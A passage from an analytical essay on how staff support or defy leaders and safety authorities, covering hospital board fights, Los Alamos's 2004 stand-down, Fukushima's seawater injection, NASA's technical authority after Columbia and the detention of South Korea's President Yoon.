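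Visibility does not explain the difference, since it was high in both cases. Fair procedure explains little of it, because superiors in both cases handled matters badly at first, and the carrier's crew kept working for weeks before any investigation had produced findings. The other four predictors all favoured the Navy, so two cases cannot show how much each contributed. The evidence is most direct for the conduct of senior officers. French threatened to resign if the government did not reinstate Gough, then gave Gough the written interpretation Gough wanted. Gilday also sided with the man his civilian superior had removed, but he did so through a recommendation, and he changed his mind when he saw the findings.

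The two commanders also acted differently, which the table does not show. Gough refused, consulted his officers and negotiated. Crozier saluted and left the ship, and nobody asked the sailors to do more for him than say goodbye. Their cheering appears to have been sincere, but it carried little risk, and they went back to work afterwards. If Crozier had stayed aboard and asked them to ignore his successor, each sailor would have had to decide whether to risk prison for him.

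## Hospitals where staff fought the board

Most doctors can legally quit, unlike Crozier's sailors. They keep their medical licences when they leave, other hospitals are usually hiring, and a small hospital that loses its emergency physicians may have to close its emergency department before it can replace them. The board has the formal power to set the budget and to appoint and dismiss the chief executive, but its members are often local business people, lawyers or retired officials who cannot easily judge for themselves whether a surgeon's results are poor. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the board's probability of being informed (E) is low and the doctors' (e) is high.

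Patients give doctors leverage over the board but also restrain how they use it. Many people choose a doctor before a hospital, so a doctor who leaves can take income away from the hospital. But a walkout could harm patients within hours, and doctors who think they are protecting patients will hesitate to carry out the threat. A board that ignores the threat may win, but it puts patients at risk if the doctors do walk out.

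### The medical staff as an organization

Doctors in an American hospital also have their own formal organization, the medical staff. Most hospitals must have one to receive payment from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. The medical staff has written bylaws, usually elects a chief of staff and does much of its work through a medical executive committee. The committee reviews the quality of care and recommends which doctors should receive "privileges", meaning permission to treat patients in that hospital. The board approves the bylaws and makes the final decision on privileges. Many members of the medical staff run their own practices or work for outside groups, so the chief executive is not their employer.

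The medical staff can hold a vote of no confidence in a chief executive, although it cannot dismiss one. The vote has no legal force, but it lets every doctor see what the others think. Doctors already have a membership list, leaders and an agreed way of voting before a dispute starts, whereas most workforces would have to organize all of these during it.

### WhidbeyHealth, January 2026

WhidbeyHealth is a public hospital district on an island north of Seattle, with a board of five elected commissioners. Its chief executive, Nathan Staggs, reported to the board, but a management company called HealthTech employed him. In June 2025 two commissioners, Marion Jouas and Gregory Richardson, wrote to HealthTech to complain of interference. The company's chairman replied that either the board or HealthTech could dismiss the chief executive, according to the Whidbey News-Times' *Hospital, HealthTech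 at odds as board eyes contract* (2026). The two sides therefore disagreed about who held formal authority before anyone had used it.

In November 2025 Staggs asked the board for a closed session. At the end of that meeting the commissioners replaced their president, James Golder, with Jouas. Golder called the change a mutual decision, but Richardson told the South Whidbey Record that administrators had complained of a commissioner's "overreach" into their work (*Hospital board votes to change president*, 2025).

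On 22 January 2026, at the first meeting for two newly elected doctors, Mark Borden and Kirk Gasper, the board voted 3–2 to dismiss Staggs. Golder, Borden and James Canby voted for the dismissal, and Jouas and Gasper voted against it. By the same margin, the board made Golder president again and named an interim chief executive whose résumé Jouas had never seen. Gasper said the motion went through without discussion or any chance to prepare.

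The meeting was public, and word of it spread while it was in progress. Doctors, nurses and other staff filled the room, threatened to quit and talked about recall elections (South Whidbey Record, *Hospital board fires CEO, reverses decision during dramatic meeting*, 2026). At one point the executive team walked out. Borden changed his mind after hearing the medical staff. Dominic Symes, a HealthTech executive, then called Golder and Canby into the hallway, and when they returned Golder announced a vote to rescind the dismissal. The board also restored Jouas as president. Staggs got his job back before the meeting ended, whereas Altman waited days for his.

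The staff needed to win over only one commissioner. Once Borden switched, the board stood 3–2 in Staggs's favour, and Golder and Canby would have lost a second vote whatever Symes said to them in the hallway. A unanimous board could have lost two members to the protest and still had its majority. Borden was also the easiest to persuade. He was a doctor who said he had run for the board to protect the medical staff, and illness had kept him from finding out what they thought.

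The protesters could see how many of them there were, as could the crowds outside the Russian parliament in 1991. The chief of staff, Bob Rookstool, insists in *Sound Off* (2026) that nobody planned the protest, which is plausible because hardly anyone had warning of the vote. This suggests that a board gains little from surprise if it announces its decision in a room open to staff.

### Retaliation or money

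Staggs told Golder during the meeting that the dismissal was retaliation for raising issues about him. Golder answered that Staggs was running the hospital into the ground and later claimed it was close to shutting down. Other people in the room said its finances were the best in years. The chief financial officer, Paul Rogers, reported that the hospital had enough cash in December to cover 27 days of expenses, up from 11 a year earlier.

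That was better than the 19 days Rogers had forecast in November, according to the South Whidbey Record's *Hospital adopts rosy budget* (2025). But the paper's *Hospital secures bond for emergency expenses* (2026) reported that the figure had fallen to 10.5 days by late March and that the credit-rating agency Moody's had just confirmed the hospital's low ratings. Cash on hand rises and falls with the timing of payments, so neither figure alone shows much about the hospital's finances. The hospital did not close, and two former commissioners, Wallin and Richardson, point to three consecutive years of surpluses. Still, Golder's worry about cash had some basis, though he may also have had a grudge.

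Few of the protesters were in a position to judge. Rookstool saw detailed accounts every month, but Rogers presented them, and most of the others probably had to rely on what the executives told them. They knew first-hand how Staggs treated them and whether their departments were growing. Nobody on the board accused Staggs of endangering patients, so the case is evidence about a board's authority in general more than its authority over safety.

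Borden said afterwards that he had been "hoodwinked", and he blamed HealthTech. According to the South Whidbey Record's *Two hospital commissioners resign in wake of controversy* (2026), its representatives had told him before the meeting that they were going to dismiss Staggs anyway, so he thought the board's vote was a formality. HealthTech did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

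### The board after the vote

Golder resigned the next day and Canby the following Monday. Rookstool called a meeting of the medical staff, and the 94 who attended agreed to declare confidence in Staggs and no confidence in HealthTech. The medical staff also voted no confidence in Borden. Borden told the Whidbey News-Times that he too had meant to resign in January, but that Staggs had asked him to stay until the board had new members (*Third WhidbeyHealth board member resigns this year*, 2026). He left in June.

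In July the commissioners voted 3–0 to end the HealthTech contract and employ Staggs directly. The South Whidbey Record's *WhidbeyHealth saves $644,000 in HealthTech exit* (2026) reports that the settlement released him from a clause that, according to HealthTech, barred him from working for the hospital for a year. By the end of the month, appointed commissioners outnumbered elected ones.

The leader came back, and the three people who had dismissed him lost the power to make the next decision. Staggs even influenced when one of them left. Voters had elected Borden only in November, and they will not fill his seat again until 2027.

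The medical staff had been right about an earlier chief executive, Ron Telles, so they could reasonably expect the board to ask their opinion of the next one. They had voted no confidence in Telles in 2022. A week later he dismissed four managers whom the hospital had brought in to help it improve, according to HeraldNet's *Administrator firings at WhidbeyHealth elicit an outcry*. The board then dismissed Telles, and a new finance chief found serious money problems that the commissioners had not known about.

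### Dismissals and appointments that held

Martha's Vineyard Hospital, on an island off Massachusetts, mishandled the dismissal of its chief executive, Joseph Woodin, in 2017 but did not reverse it. The board's chairman, Timothy Sweet, asked Woodin without warning to sign a statement that he was resigning for personal reasons. Woodin refused and told the Vineyard Gazette that Sweet had fired him. The trustees had not formally voted on the dismissal, so they confirmed it at an emergency meeting two days later, with one dissent. Sweet apologized for the mess but stood by the decision.

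Woodin was not reinstated, even though the dismissal was poorly handled. The trustees were nearly united, and they had a familiar successor in Timothy Walsh, who had run the hospital for 16 years and came out of retirement to take over. Woodin had been there for only 13 months. The outcry came mainly from the public, who could embarrass the board but, unlike staff, couldn't close an operating theatre. Nearly 150 comments appeared on the Gazette's website, but the paper reported no threats by doctors or nurses to leave.

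Staff sometimes want a leader removed when the board wants to keep him. At Willis-Knighton Health System in Louisiana, the medical executive committee signed a letter calling for the chief executive, James Elrod, to resign. Local television had reported that Elrod tried to have two administrators dismissed for disloyalty to him, which a spokesperson disputed. The board met within days and voted to keep him, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Willis-Knighton board stands by CEO despite physicians’ discontent*. A chief of cardiology then resigned. A health system can absorb one resignation, even a senior one. The board's chairman was also a doctor, which may have made it harder to dismiss the decision as one made by people who didn't understand medicine.

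At Summa Health in Ohio, more than 240 physicians signed a letter of no confidence in the chief executive, Thomas Malone, who resigned several weeks later. Healthcare Dive traces the final break to his decision to replace a group of emergency physicians that had served one of Summa's hospitals for decades. The new group's head was married to a physician who had known about the contract talks. One of Malone's supporters saw the staff as divided between those who accepted change and those who wanted to go on as before, and the board's letter praised his record on quality and finances.

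### A secret ballot in Oregon

PeaceHealth, a hospital system in the Pacific Northwest, provoked a similar fight in February 2026. It told Eugene Emergency Physicians, a local group of 41 with 35 years' service, that ApolloMD, an Atlanta company, would take over its work. The medical staff responded with a confidential electronic vote. *'No confidence in leadership'* (Eckert, 2026) reports that 93 percent of the 367 ballots expressed no confidence in Jim McGovern, the chief hospital executive, and Kim Ruscher, the chief medical officer. More than three-quarters of eligible staff voted, so about 70 percent of all those eligible expressed no confidence.

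At WhidbeyHealth, a doctor who disagreed with the crowd would have had to say so in front of it. PeaceHealth's doctors voted in secret, so pressure from colleagues explains much less of the result. The vote alone did not change PeaceHealth's position, and the organization said it supported its executives. Even the chief of staff, Will Emerson, called the vote symbolic.

In March the medical executive committee sent the system's board more than 300 pages of documents. The committee alleged that McGovern, who had no Oregon medical licence, had tried to influence clinical decisions, and it reprimanded him for endangering patients. PeaceHealth put him on leave in April. Meanwhile, the emergency physicians had gone to federal court under a 2025 state law that limits corporate control of medical practice. Oregon's governor asked PeaceHealth for progress by 8 May. PeaceHealth abandoned the ApolloMD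 plan on 6 May, during the court hearings (Eckert, 2026, *With ApolloMD out, PeaceHealth changes its plan*), and dismissed McGovern eight days later (Eckert, 2026, *PeaceHealth fires top Oregon hospital executive, effective immediately*).

The Oregon Nurses Association credited the lawsuits, the politicians and the staff's solidarity, and the order of events does not show how much each contributed. Outside enforcement clearly mattered, though, and here it worked against the people in charge. A governing body that counts on courts and regulators should check whether the law is likely to support it. PeaceHealth gave up its decision on emergency staffing but kept control of the succession. In October it permanently appointed Heather Wall, its own interim choice, to McGovern's post, where her task includes regaining the workforce's trust in its leaders, as Dunne noted in *Restoring trust* (2026).

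### Bristol's heart surgeons

Loyalty among doctors can also protect a colleague whose patients are dying. This happened at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England. A public inquiry into children's heart surgery there, led by the lawyer Ian Kennedy, estimated in 2001 that 30 to 35 more babies under one had died after open-heart surgery between 1991 and 1995 than would have at a typical English unit.

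James Wisheart was one of the two surgeons who operated on these children. For part of the period he was also the hospital trust's medical director, so anyone worried about his results had to complain to an organization in which he was the most senior doctor. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist who arrived in 1988, wrote to the chief executive, John Roylance, in 1990 and later collected figures on deaths. Roylance, who was also a doctor, could have stopped the operations, but he thought clinicians should sort out clinical problems and left this one to them.

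The disagreement peaked on the evening of 11 January 1995, when the surgeons, anaesthetists and cardiologists met to decide whether the other surgeon, Janardan Dhasmana, should operate on a toddler, Joshua Loveday, the next day. Dhasmana planned to switch the two main arteries leaving Joshua's heart. A doctor at the Department of Health had urged the trust not to go ahead, but only Bolsin opposed the operation at the meeting. It took place as planned, and Joshua died during it.

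In 1998 the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, struck off Wisheart and Roylance and barred Dhasmana from operating on children for three years. Bolsin had by then moved to Australia. The surgeons' colleagues had protected them, and the chief executive had defended the clinicians' independence. Kennedy's inquiry criticized a "club culture" but did not find that these people were indifferent to the children. Some may have assumed that others had checked the results, much as Hofling's nurses assumed that a doctor's dose was safe.

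If the trust board had asked the heart team for its opinion that evening, it would have heard near-unanimous support for the operation. The protests at WhidbeyHealth and PeaceHealth were also nearly unanimous, and that was the most impressive thing about them. Doctors know more about medicine than a board does, but they are poorly placed to judge a colleague they depend on, and someone outside the team needed to read the Bristol figures.

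### Two suspended surgeons in Aberdeen

In 2015 NHS Grampian, the public health board for north-east Scotland, faced opposition over its suspension of two surgeons at Aberdeen Royal Infirmary, Zygmunt Krukowski and Wendy Craig. The board had suspended them after an internal review of bullying and harassment claims, but their supporters said managers were taking revenge on whistleblowers. Outsiders could not easily tell which account was right. The Press and Journal reported that about 1,400 people signed a petition for the surgeons' return, and that 21 medical professionals asked the Scottish health secretary for a judge-led inquiry into the board's management.

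If the supporters were right, the petition defended people who, like Bolsin, had tried to protect patients. If the managers were right, it pressed a hospital to take back two people who had mistreated colleagues, and staff who are afraid of a surgeon may not speak up when he makes a mistake. Both accounts could have been partly true, since an official Scottish review had found serious problems with the hospital's leadership and had also condemned the behaviour of a minority of its doctors.

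The signatures were weak evidence for either account. One of the best-known signatories, Colonel Michael Stewart, a former honorary surgeon to the Queen, praised Krukowski's skill and integrity. Krukowski had first trained him in 1979, so Stewart could speak about Krukowski's character and surgery but not necessarily about how he treated colleagues in Aberdeen 36 years later. NHS Grampian would not comment on individual cases, which protected the privacy of the surgeons and anyone who had complained about them but meant the public heard much more from one side. Lewis Macdonald, a local member of the Scottish Parliament, called for full publication of the Royal College of Surgeons of England's review of the surgical department, which would have let the petitioners check their support for the surgeons against its findings.

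## Engineering organizations where staff and safety authority clashed

Supporters of the suspended Aberdeen surgeons could not see the evidence against the surgeons. Engineers and physicists are often better able to judge a safety order in their field, because it usually rests on measurements, inventories or test results that they know how to check.

### Los Alamos stops work

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico designs and maintains nuclear weapons. In 2004 it had about 14,000 workers, and the University of California ran it under a contract with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy. Its director, Pete Nanos, was a retired vice admiral with a doctorate in physics. He had taken over in early 2003, after financial and security scandals forced out his predecessor.

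On 7 July 2004 staff reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later a laser partially blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. Nanos consulted the university and the NNSA, and on 16 July he halted all work he had not designated as critical. In this case the leader himself used safety authority. The bodies above him agreed with the decision, and the staff who opposed it had no rival leader to follow.

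*Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, describes how managers sorted the work into 384 activities. The 341 least risky ones, such as office work, had all restarted by mid-August. Most of the 18 highest-risk activities, which included work with nuclear materials, restarted later, between October and February.

When Nanos explained the order, he warned that the university could lose its contract because of "cowboys" who ignored the rules, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004). He also called them "buttheads" and said he would restart the laboratory with ten people if he had to. Within ten days, some employees had put bumper stickers on their cars that read "Striving for a Work-free Safe Zone", according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Nuclear Lab's 'Cowboy Culture'* (2004).

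The disks had never existed. News reports suggested this in mid-August, and the NNSA confirmed it in January 2005. Nanos explained the mistake to Congress in March, in a hearing published as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *A Review of Security Initiatives at DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2005). A custodian had entered two barcode labels in the tracking system, but nobody had attached them to disks. Two employees then falsified an inventory sheet to show that the disks were there. Although no disks were missing, the laboratory's controls had failed, and the NNSA withheld $5.8 million of the university's $8.7 million performance fee.

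### Two sets of accident figures

Brad Holian, a theoretical physicist who had worked at Los Alamos for 32 years, spent part of the shutdown comparing its accident record with those of other laboratories. In *Is There Really a Cowboy Culture of Arrogance at Los Alamos?* (Holian, 2004), he concluded that Los Alamos was at least as safe as its peers. The standard measure is recordable injuries per 100 person-years of work. *Los Alamos Workers Debate the Lab's Safety, Morale, and Leadership* (Holian, 2005) put the rate at the end of 2003 at 1.9 for Los Alamos, 2.3 for Oak Ridge, 3.2 for Sandia and 3.3 for Lawrence Livermore.

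The head of the laboratory's safety division, Lee McAtee, disagreed. McAtee (2005) compared the same rate of 1.9 with an average of 1.7 for the Department of Energy's 27 research contractors, and wrote that the laboratory's rate had risen from 1.5 in 2001. Holian gave the 2001 figure as 1.8, which would make the increase only 0.1.

Holian's comparison is the fairer test of whether these scientists were unusually careless, because the other three laboratories did similar work. But injury rates mostly count minor accidents, so they are a poor guide to the chance of a rare disaster. In the 15 months before the shutdown, subcontractors narrowly escaped death at an electrical cabinet, and a crane hit a power line. The shutdown reviews then found 430 problems that staff had to fix before restarting work and 3,047 that could wait. These totals are weak evidence of unusual carelessness, because a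 search this thorough would find many problems at any large laboratory, and nobody had searched the others in the same way.

Holian also pointed out that the injury rate rose during the shutdown, from 2.0 for January to June 2004 to 2.5 for January to September. If people worked about the same number of hours in each quarter, the rate for July to September alone was

3 × 2.5 − 2 × 2.0 = 3.5.

He blamed stress and the rush to meet deadlines. Employees under scrutiny may also have reported injuries they would previously have ignored, so better reporting may explain part of the higher figure.

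The two sides also disagreed about the shutdown's cost. The laboratory estimated $121 million and the NNSA gave an upper limit of $370 million, while a banner on a staff blog claimed about $850 million. GAO judged both official figures inaccurate because the laboratory had not recorded how much time its staff spent on the shutdown. Much of the gap between them came from how each side counted partly reopened departments. For example, if a department cost $10,000 a day and spent a tenth of its time on the most hazardous work, the laboratory would count a loss of $1,000 a day once everything else had restarted, while the NNSA would still count the full $10,000.

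### An anonymous revolt

Doug Roberts, a computer scientist at the laboratory, started the blog after the laboratory's online newspaper rejected critical submissions from him and his colleagues. A New York Times article of 1 May 2005, reposted as *Bill Broad's Broadside Final Word* (2008), reported more than 100,000 visits and 5,000 comments since January. Roberts guessed that between 200 and 500 employees were taking part, or at most 3.6 percent of the workforce. A petition on the blog calling for Nanos's removal had drawn more than 100 posts, most anonymous.

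Anonymity made signing safe but weakened the petition as evidence, because readers could not tell how many signatories worked at Los Alamos. PeaceHealth's secret ballot, by contrast, had a list of eligible voters and a turnout figure. Holian signed under his own name in February and retired a month later, so he had little to lose. The resignation of Thomas Meyer, an associate director who oversaw 2,000 people, was probably more damaging. He resigned during the shutdown and later accused Nanos of shifting blame and intimidating staff who were trying to follow complex safety rules.

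The university had to decide whether to compete for a contract it had held without competition for more than 60 years. Some analysts told the Times that it could not make a credible bid with Nanos in charge. On 5 May, members of a House subcommittee read the blog aloud at a hearing. Kestenbaum (2005) reported in *Los Alamos National Lab Blog Draws Ire on Hill* that Representative Diana DeGette compared the complaints to those of high school students, and that Representative Bart Stupak asked why the country needed Los Alamos at all. Stupak also worried about who would carry on the reforms if Nanos left.

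Nanos announced the next day that he was leaving for another government agency. He gave no reason, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Los Alamos director steps down*, and the university's president praised his work. Roberts said he had no way of knowing whether the blog had played a part.

### Resentment or bad evidence

One interpretation is that employees who disliked being controlled drove out a director who was trying to protect them. The bumper stickers appeared before anyone outside the investigation had reason to doubt that the disks were real. A 2001 report to the laboratory's management had already found that employees saw safety and security rules as an obstacle to their science. People who wanted stricter controls also had reason to keep quiet. An auditor, Chuck Montano, told the Los Angeles Times that managers had taken away his duties after he found that as many as 35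 percent of employees were not following purchasing rules.

The other interpretation is that the order was defensible, but Nanos undermined it with poor evidence and insults. In the first weeks, scientists who spoke to Physics Today seemed sombre but willing, and one called the extra training "a slightly bitter pill". By November, after the reports about the disks, a weapons scientist told the magazine that Nanos had sown discontent and "there is now a lush garden" (*LANL Resumes Work, Morale Stays Low*, 2004). Support could also have faded simply because the shutdown lasted so long.

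Resentment explains why some staff mocked the order from the start, but the second interpretation better explains why opposition grew. Nanos could also have shut down individual facilities instead. The NNSA's site manager had discussed a series of these limited shutdowns, and a week earlier the laboratory had closed part of one nuclear site over a specific violation. With limited shutdowns, managers would have had to show each group what was wrong with its own work, and groups with good records could have kept working.

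The general shutdown did not reach everyone who needed it. In March 2005, three workers inhaled plutonium while repairing a tank, after a poorly trained radiation technician let them take off contaminated respirators. Stupak told the subcommittee that the technician had received no retraining because the laboratory had classed radiation protection as essential and exempted it from the shutdown (House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *A Review of Ongoing Management Concerns at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, 2005). Government auditors were still finding safety problems in 2007 (Claims Journal's *GAO*, 2007).

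In an article summarized in *Structure, not scientists to blame for Los Alamos failings* (2011), the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson argues that officials blamed the culture at Los Alamos when the laboratory's management structure was more likely at fault. Gusterson, who has studied weapons scientists since the 1980s, writes that after a consortium led by the engineering company Bechtel took over in 2006, managers discouraged scientists from raising concerns that could affect their bonuses.

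Nobody reversed the shutdown, and the university and the NNSA could still order another, but Nanos no longer could. A future director could reasonably conclude that a drastic safety order would be obeyed but that he would lose his job for giving it.

### Seawater at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. By the next afternoon workers had pumped about 80,000 litres of fresh water into the Unit 1 reactor and were running out. At 14:54 the plant manager, Masao Yoshida, told them to switch to seawater, according to the company's own investigation (TEPCO, 2011). The reactor building exploded before the new line was ready, injuring workers and damaging the hoses. Seawater began to flow at 19:04.

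About 20 minutes later, a TEPCO executive stationed at the prime minister's office reported that Prime Minister Naoto Kan had not yet approved the injection. Kan had asked whether seawater might restart a nuclear chain reaction, and his advisers were still discussing it. TEPCO found that staff at headquarters felt they could not proceed without Kan's approval, and that the executive expected to negotiate a quick end to the pause. Headquarters and the plant agreed to stop the injection.

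Yoshida thought the pumps cooling the reactor had to keep running. *Disregard Tepco order, boss told plant workers* (The Japan Times, 2011) reported that he told workers to ignore his coming order to stop pumping. He then announced the halt over a video link to Tokyo, but the pumps kept running. TEPCO believed for more than two months that they had stopped for 55 minutes.

The workers may have trusted Yoshida personally, but they had other reasons to follow him. He was their immediate superior, and they knew what happens to a reactor without cooling. They also did not need to guess what hundreds of colleagues would do, because a few people could keep the pumps going. This was not a confrontation by the definition used for the other cases, because headquarters did not know anyone had disobeyed.

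Yoshida's override should not be counted as a safety failure. His superiors' order to stop injecting seawater did not rest on a technical finding that seawater was dangerous, and it may not have come from the government. The chief cabinet secretary, Yukio Edano, said in May that he, Kan and the industry minister had learned of the supposed suspension only long afterwards (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2011). TEPCO's officials seem to have acted on what they thought Kan wanted. The Japanese parliament's investigation commission later criticized Kan's office for disrupting the chain of command, and TEPCO's headquarters for giving the plant too little technical support.

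Yoshida's decision was sound given what he knew, and a senior TEPCO executive publicly called it correct. It is less certain how much the decision helped, because much of the core had probably melted already, and later studies indicated that a large part of the water leaked into other pipes before reaching the core.

The deception also left the people managing the disaster with a false record of what had happened to the reactor for weeks, and TEPCO reprimanded Yoshida for not reporting what had happened. A reckless plant manager could use the same deception to keep a dangerous reactor running. If Yoshida had refused openly, headquarters could have heard his reasons and withdrawn the order, though he might have lost time he thought he could not spare.

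### NASA's safety staff before Columbia

Safety staff at NASA had the opposite problem from Nanos. They had a formal role in every important decision about the space shuttle but rarely had enough information to challenge one.

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched, a piece of insulating foam fell from the fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit, but shuttle managers did not pursue the pictures. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry. The shuttle broke apart, and all seven astronauts died.

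The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, led by retired admiral Harold Gehman, published its report in August 2003. It found that managers had in effect asked engineers to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when they should have demanded proof that it was safe. The engineers could not prove it was unsafe without pictures of the wing. Safety staff attended the meetings but contributed little.

The board attributed the safety staff's silence partly to how NASA organized them. The safety office at headquarters had no direct command over safety staff at the space centres, who depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding. Safety staff also lacked good data on trends in past problems. In a meeting, they could either approve the programme's analysis or argue against people who had more information and more analysts. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the safety staff had formal authority,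 while the programme had the real authority that comes with information.

Even after the accident, many people at NASA doubted that light foam could have broken the wing's hard leading edge. In July 2003 investigators fired a piece of foam at a section of wing at about the speed of the original impact, and it punched a hole roughly 40 centimetres across. The test settled the argument after calculations had failed to. During the flight, nobody in the safety organization had the money or standing to order such a test.

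### An independent technical authority

The board recommended a technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and have sole power to grant waivers from them. It would also analyse hazards, decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. One of the board's models was the US Navy's reactor programme, which keeps technical decisions separate from operational pressure.

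NASA gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to individual experts called technical warrant holders. Each was responsible for a particular system, such as the shuttle, or a discipline, such as materials. In 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, the agency replaced the warrants with a system that ran through the space centres. NASA now has three lines of technical authority, for engineering, safety and crew health. The people who hold this authority get their funding from outside the programmes they review, and they can take a disagreement up their own chain of command as far as the administrator.

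The revised system puts the authority closer to the engineers who do the work, though it gives programme managers more freedom than the board had proposed. A manager who disagrees with a technical authority may proceed at his own risk during the appeal, but only if he informs the level above. When a decision leaves people in danger, the technical authorities must also agree that the risk is acceptable, and the people who will bear it must consent.

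In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off its external tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, so the main risk was to the vehicle. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections but did not try to block the flight, partly because they agreed that the crew could shelter there. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

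The safe landing is poor evidence that Griffin was right. Even if the chance of losing the shuttle had been one in 100, about 99 out of 100 such flights would have landed safely. Unlike in the Columbia case, the objection reached the top of the agency, and a named person took responsibility for rejecting it.

The technical side fared better in February 2009. A valve had broken on the previous shuttle flight, and engineers could not rule out that a fragment would rupture a fuel line on the next one. After a launch review of more than 12 hours, managers postponed the flight for further tests and inspections, and it took off in March. In August 2024 NASA decided to bring Boeing's Starliner capsule back from the space station without its two astronauts, although Boeing believed the capsule could carry them safely. NASA's managers and technical authorities agreed, so the case does not show whether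 the technical authorities could have prevailed without the managers' support.

Outsiders cannot see how often a technical authority backs down in private. The public record supports the modest claim that independent funding and a separate chain of command have helped keep objections from being dropped before someone senior has to answer them.

### Evidence that experts accept

The staff at Los Alamos could check the claim about the disks, and it turned out to be false. Yoshida's crew heard no technical reason to stop pumping, while NASA's engineers agreed to wait in 2009 because nobody could show them that the valve was safe. In all three organizations, leaders could use their rank to control what people did for a time, but their rank did not persuade specialists who thought they understood the hazard better than whoever gave the order.

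A safety body therefore needs its own analysts and money for its own tests so that it can produce evidence before a dispute starts. It also has to explain what its evidence does not cover. Nanos might have kept more support if he had said in July that the disks could be an inventory error and that he was stopping the most hazardous work because of the near-misses.

Experts can also accept the wrong evidence. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without destroying one, and people at NASA gradually came to treat it as a maintenance problem. A vote among them in January 2003 might well have favoured carrying on, as the Bristol heart team did. The foam test changed their minds because it did not depend on experience of previous flights.

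## Organizations that faced the same test twice

Los Alamos physicists and NASA engineers work under different laws, contracts and managers, so any of these could explain why one group turned against a safety order and the other accepted one. The cause is easier to identify when one organization goes through the same kind of confrontation twice with different results. Its history and culture stay roughly the same, so they cannot explain the change on their own. John Stuart Mill described this reasoning in 1843 and called it the method of difference.

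Suppose the share of staff who side with the leader in round t is

s(t) = a + b·x(t) + e(t)

where a stands for everything about the organization that stays the same, x(t) for something that varies, such as the number of police at the gate, b for the effect of that thing, and e(t) for chance. Subtracting round 1 from round 2 gives

s(2) − s(1) = b·[x(2) − x(1)] + e(2) − e(1)

and a drops out, so a researcher does not have to measure the organization's culture. The difficulty is that several things usually change at once. If five did, there are five unknown effects and only one equation.

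### The South Korean president's guards

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Soldiers broke windows to get in but did not use enough force to remove the lawmakers. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later credited this partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

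The assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December. This suspended his powers but left him in his official residence, where the armed Presidential Security Service continued to guard him. On 31 December a Seoul court issued a warrant to detain him on suspicion of insurrection.

Investigators from the national anti-corruption agency came to detain Yoon Suk Yeol on 3 January 2025. About 100 investigators and police escorts entered the compound, where about 200 guards and soldiers stood arm in arm to block them. Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court finalizes 7-year sentence for ex-President Yoon* (2026) describes human shields and a blockade of buses. The investigators gave up after about five and a half hours. The acting president, Choi Sang-mok, had authority over the guards but did not order them to let the investigators in.

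The investigators returned before dawn on 15 January with about 3,000 police, who used ladders to climb over the buses. Lawmakers from Yoon's party formed a human wall of their own, and a special counsel later charged four of them with obstruction, according to The Korea Times' *4 PPP lawmakers indicted for blocking investigators from detaining ex-President Yoon* (2026). Most of the guards stayed indoors or had taken leave. The investigators detained Yoon that morning without a serious clash.

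### What changed in twelve days

The larger police force was the most visible change. The head of the security service, Park Chong-jun, had also resigned on 10 January, the day he reported to the police for questioning. His deputy, Kim Seong-hoon, took over and still wanted to resist.

The anti-corruption agency then warned the guards that anyone who blocked the warrant could be prosecuted and lose their job and pension rights. It added that guards who refused an unlawful order to block the warrant would not be punished. Police were also trying to identify individual guards from footage of the earlier standoff.

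Some of the service's staff dissented openly. One wrote on its internal network that obstructing the warrant was illegal. Kim had the post taken down, but it reappeared after colleagues objected. This happened before the police arrived in large numbers, so their arrival cannot have caused all the dissent, although everyone knew a bigger operation was coming.

The captain's bet shows why it is hard to say which change mattered most. Suppose a guard gains 1 from having resisted if his side wins. On 3 January he expects to lose 1 if it fails, so he resists only if he thinks its chance of winning is above 50 percent. He puts that chance at 80 percent and resists. By 15 January he expects to lose 5, which raises the threshold to about 83 percent, and he puts the chance at 20 percent, so he stays indoors. Either change alone would have kept him indoors, since 20 percent is below the first threshold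 and 80 percent is below the second. Guards who reasoned this way were joining the likely winner, as Singh found officers do in coups.

Devotion to Yoon is unlikely to have faded much in 12 days, yet most of the guards behaved differently the second time. Many of those who linked arms on 3 January were therefore probably following their chief, doing what they took to be their job, or unsure whether the warrant was lawful. Its lawfulness had since become harder to doubt, because a court had rejected an objection from Yoon's lawyers and then issued a second warrant.

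The courts took much longer to settle the matter. A trial court sentenced Yoon to five years in prison in January 2026 for using the guards to block his arrest and for other offences. An appeal court raised this to seven years in April, and the Supreme Court upheld it on 9 July. The sentence also covered his exclusion of nine ministers from the cabinet meeting before the decree, and a false document meant to make the decree look legal. *韩国最高法院维持尹锡悦涉嫌妨碍逮捕案二审判决* (张 and 孙, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, also reports that the Supreme Court found the agency's investigation lawful.

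Yoon decided not to challenge the conviction in the Constitutional Court, according to The Korea Times' *Yoon not to file constitutional appeal against his conviction* (2026). Another court had sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection, and that case was still on appeal in July.

### A supermarket chain in 2014

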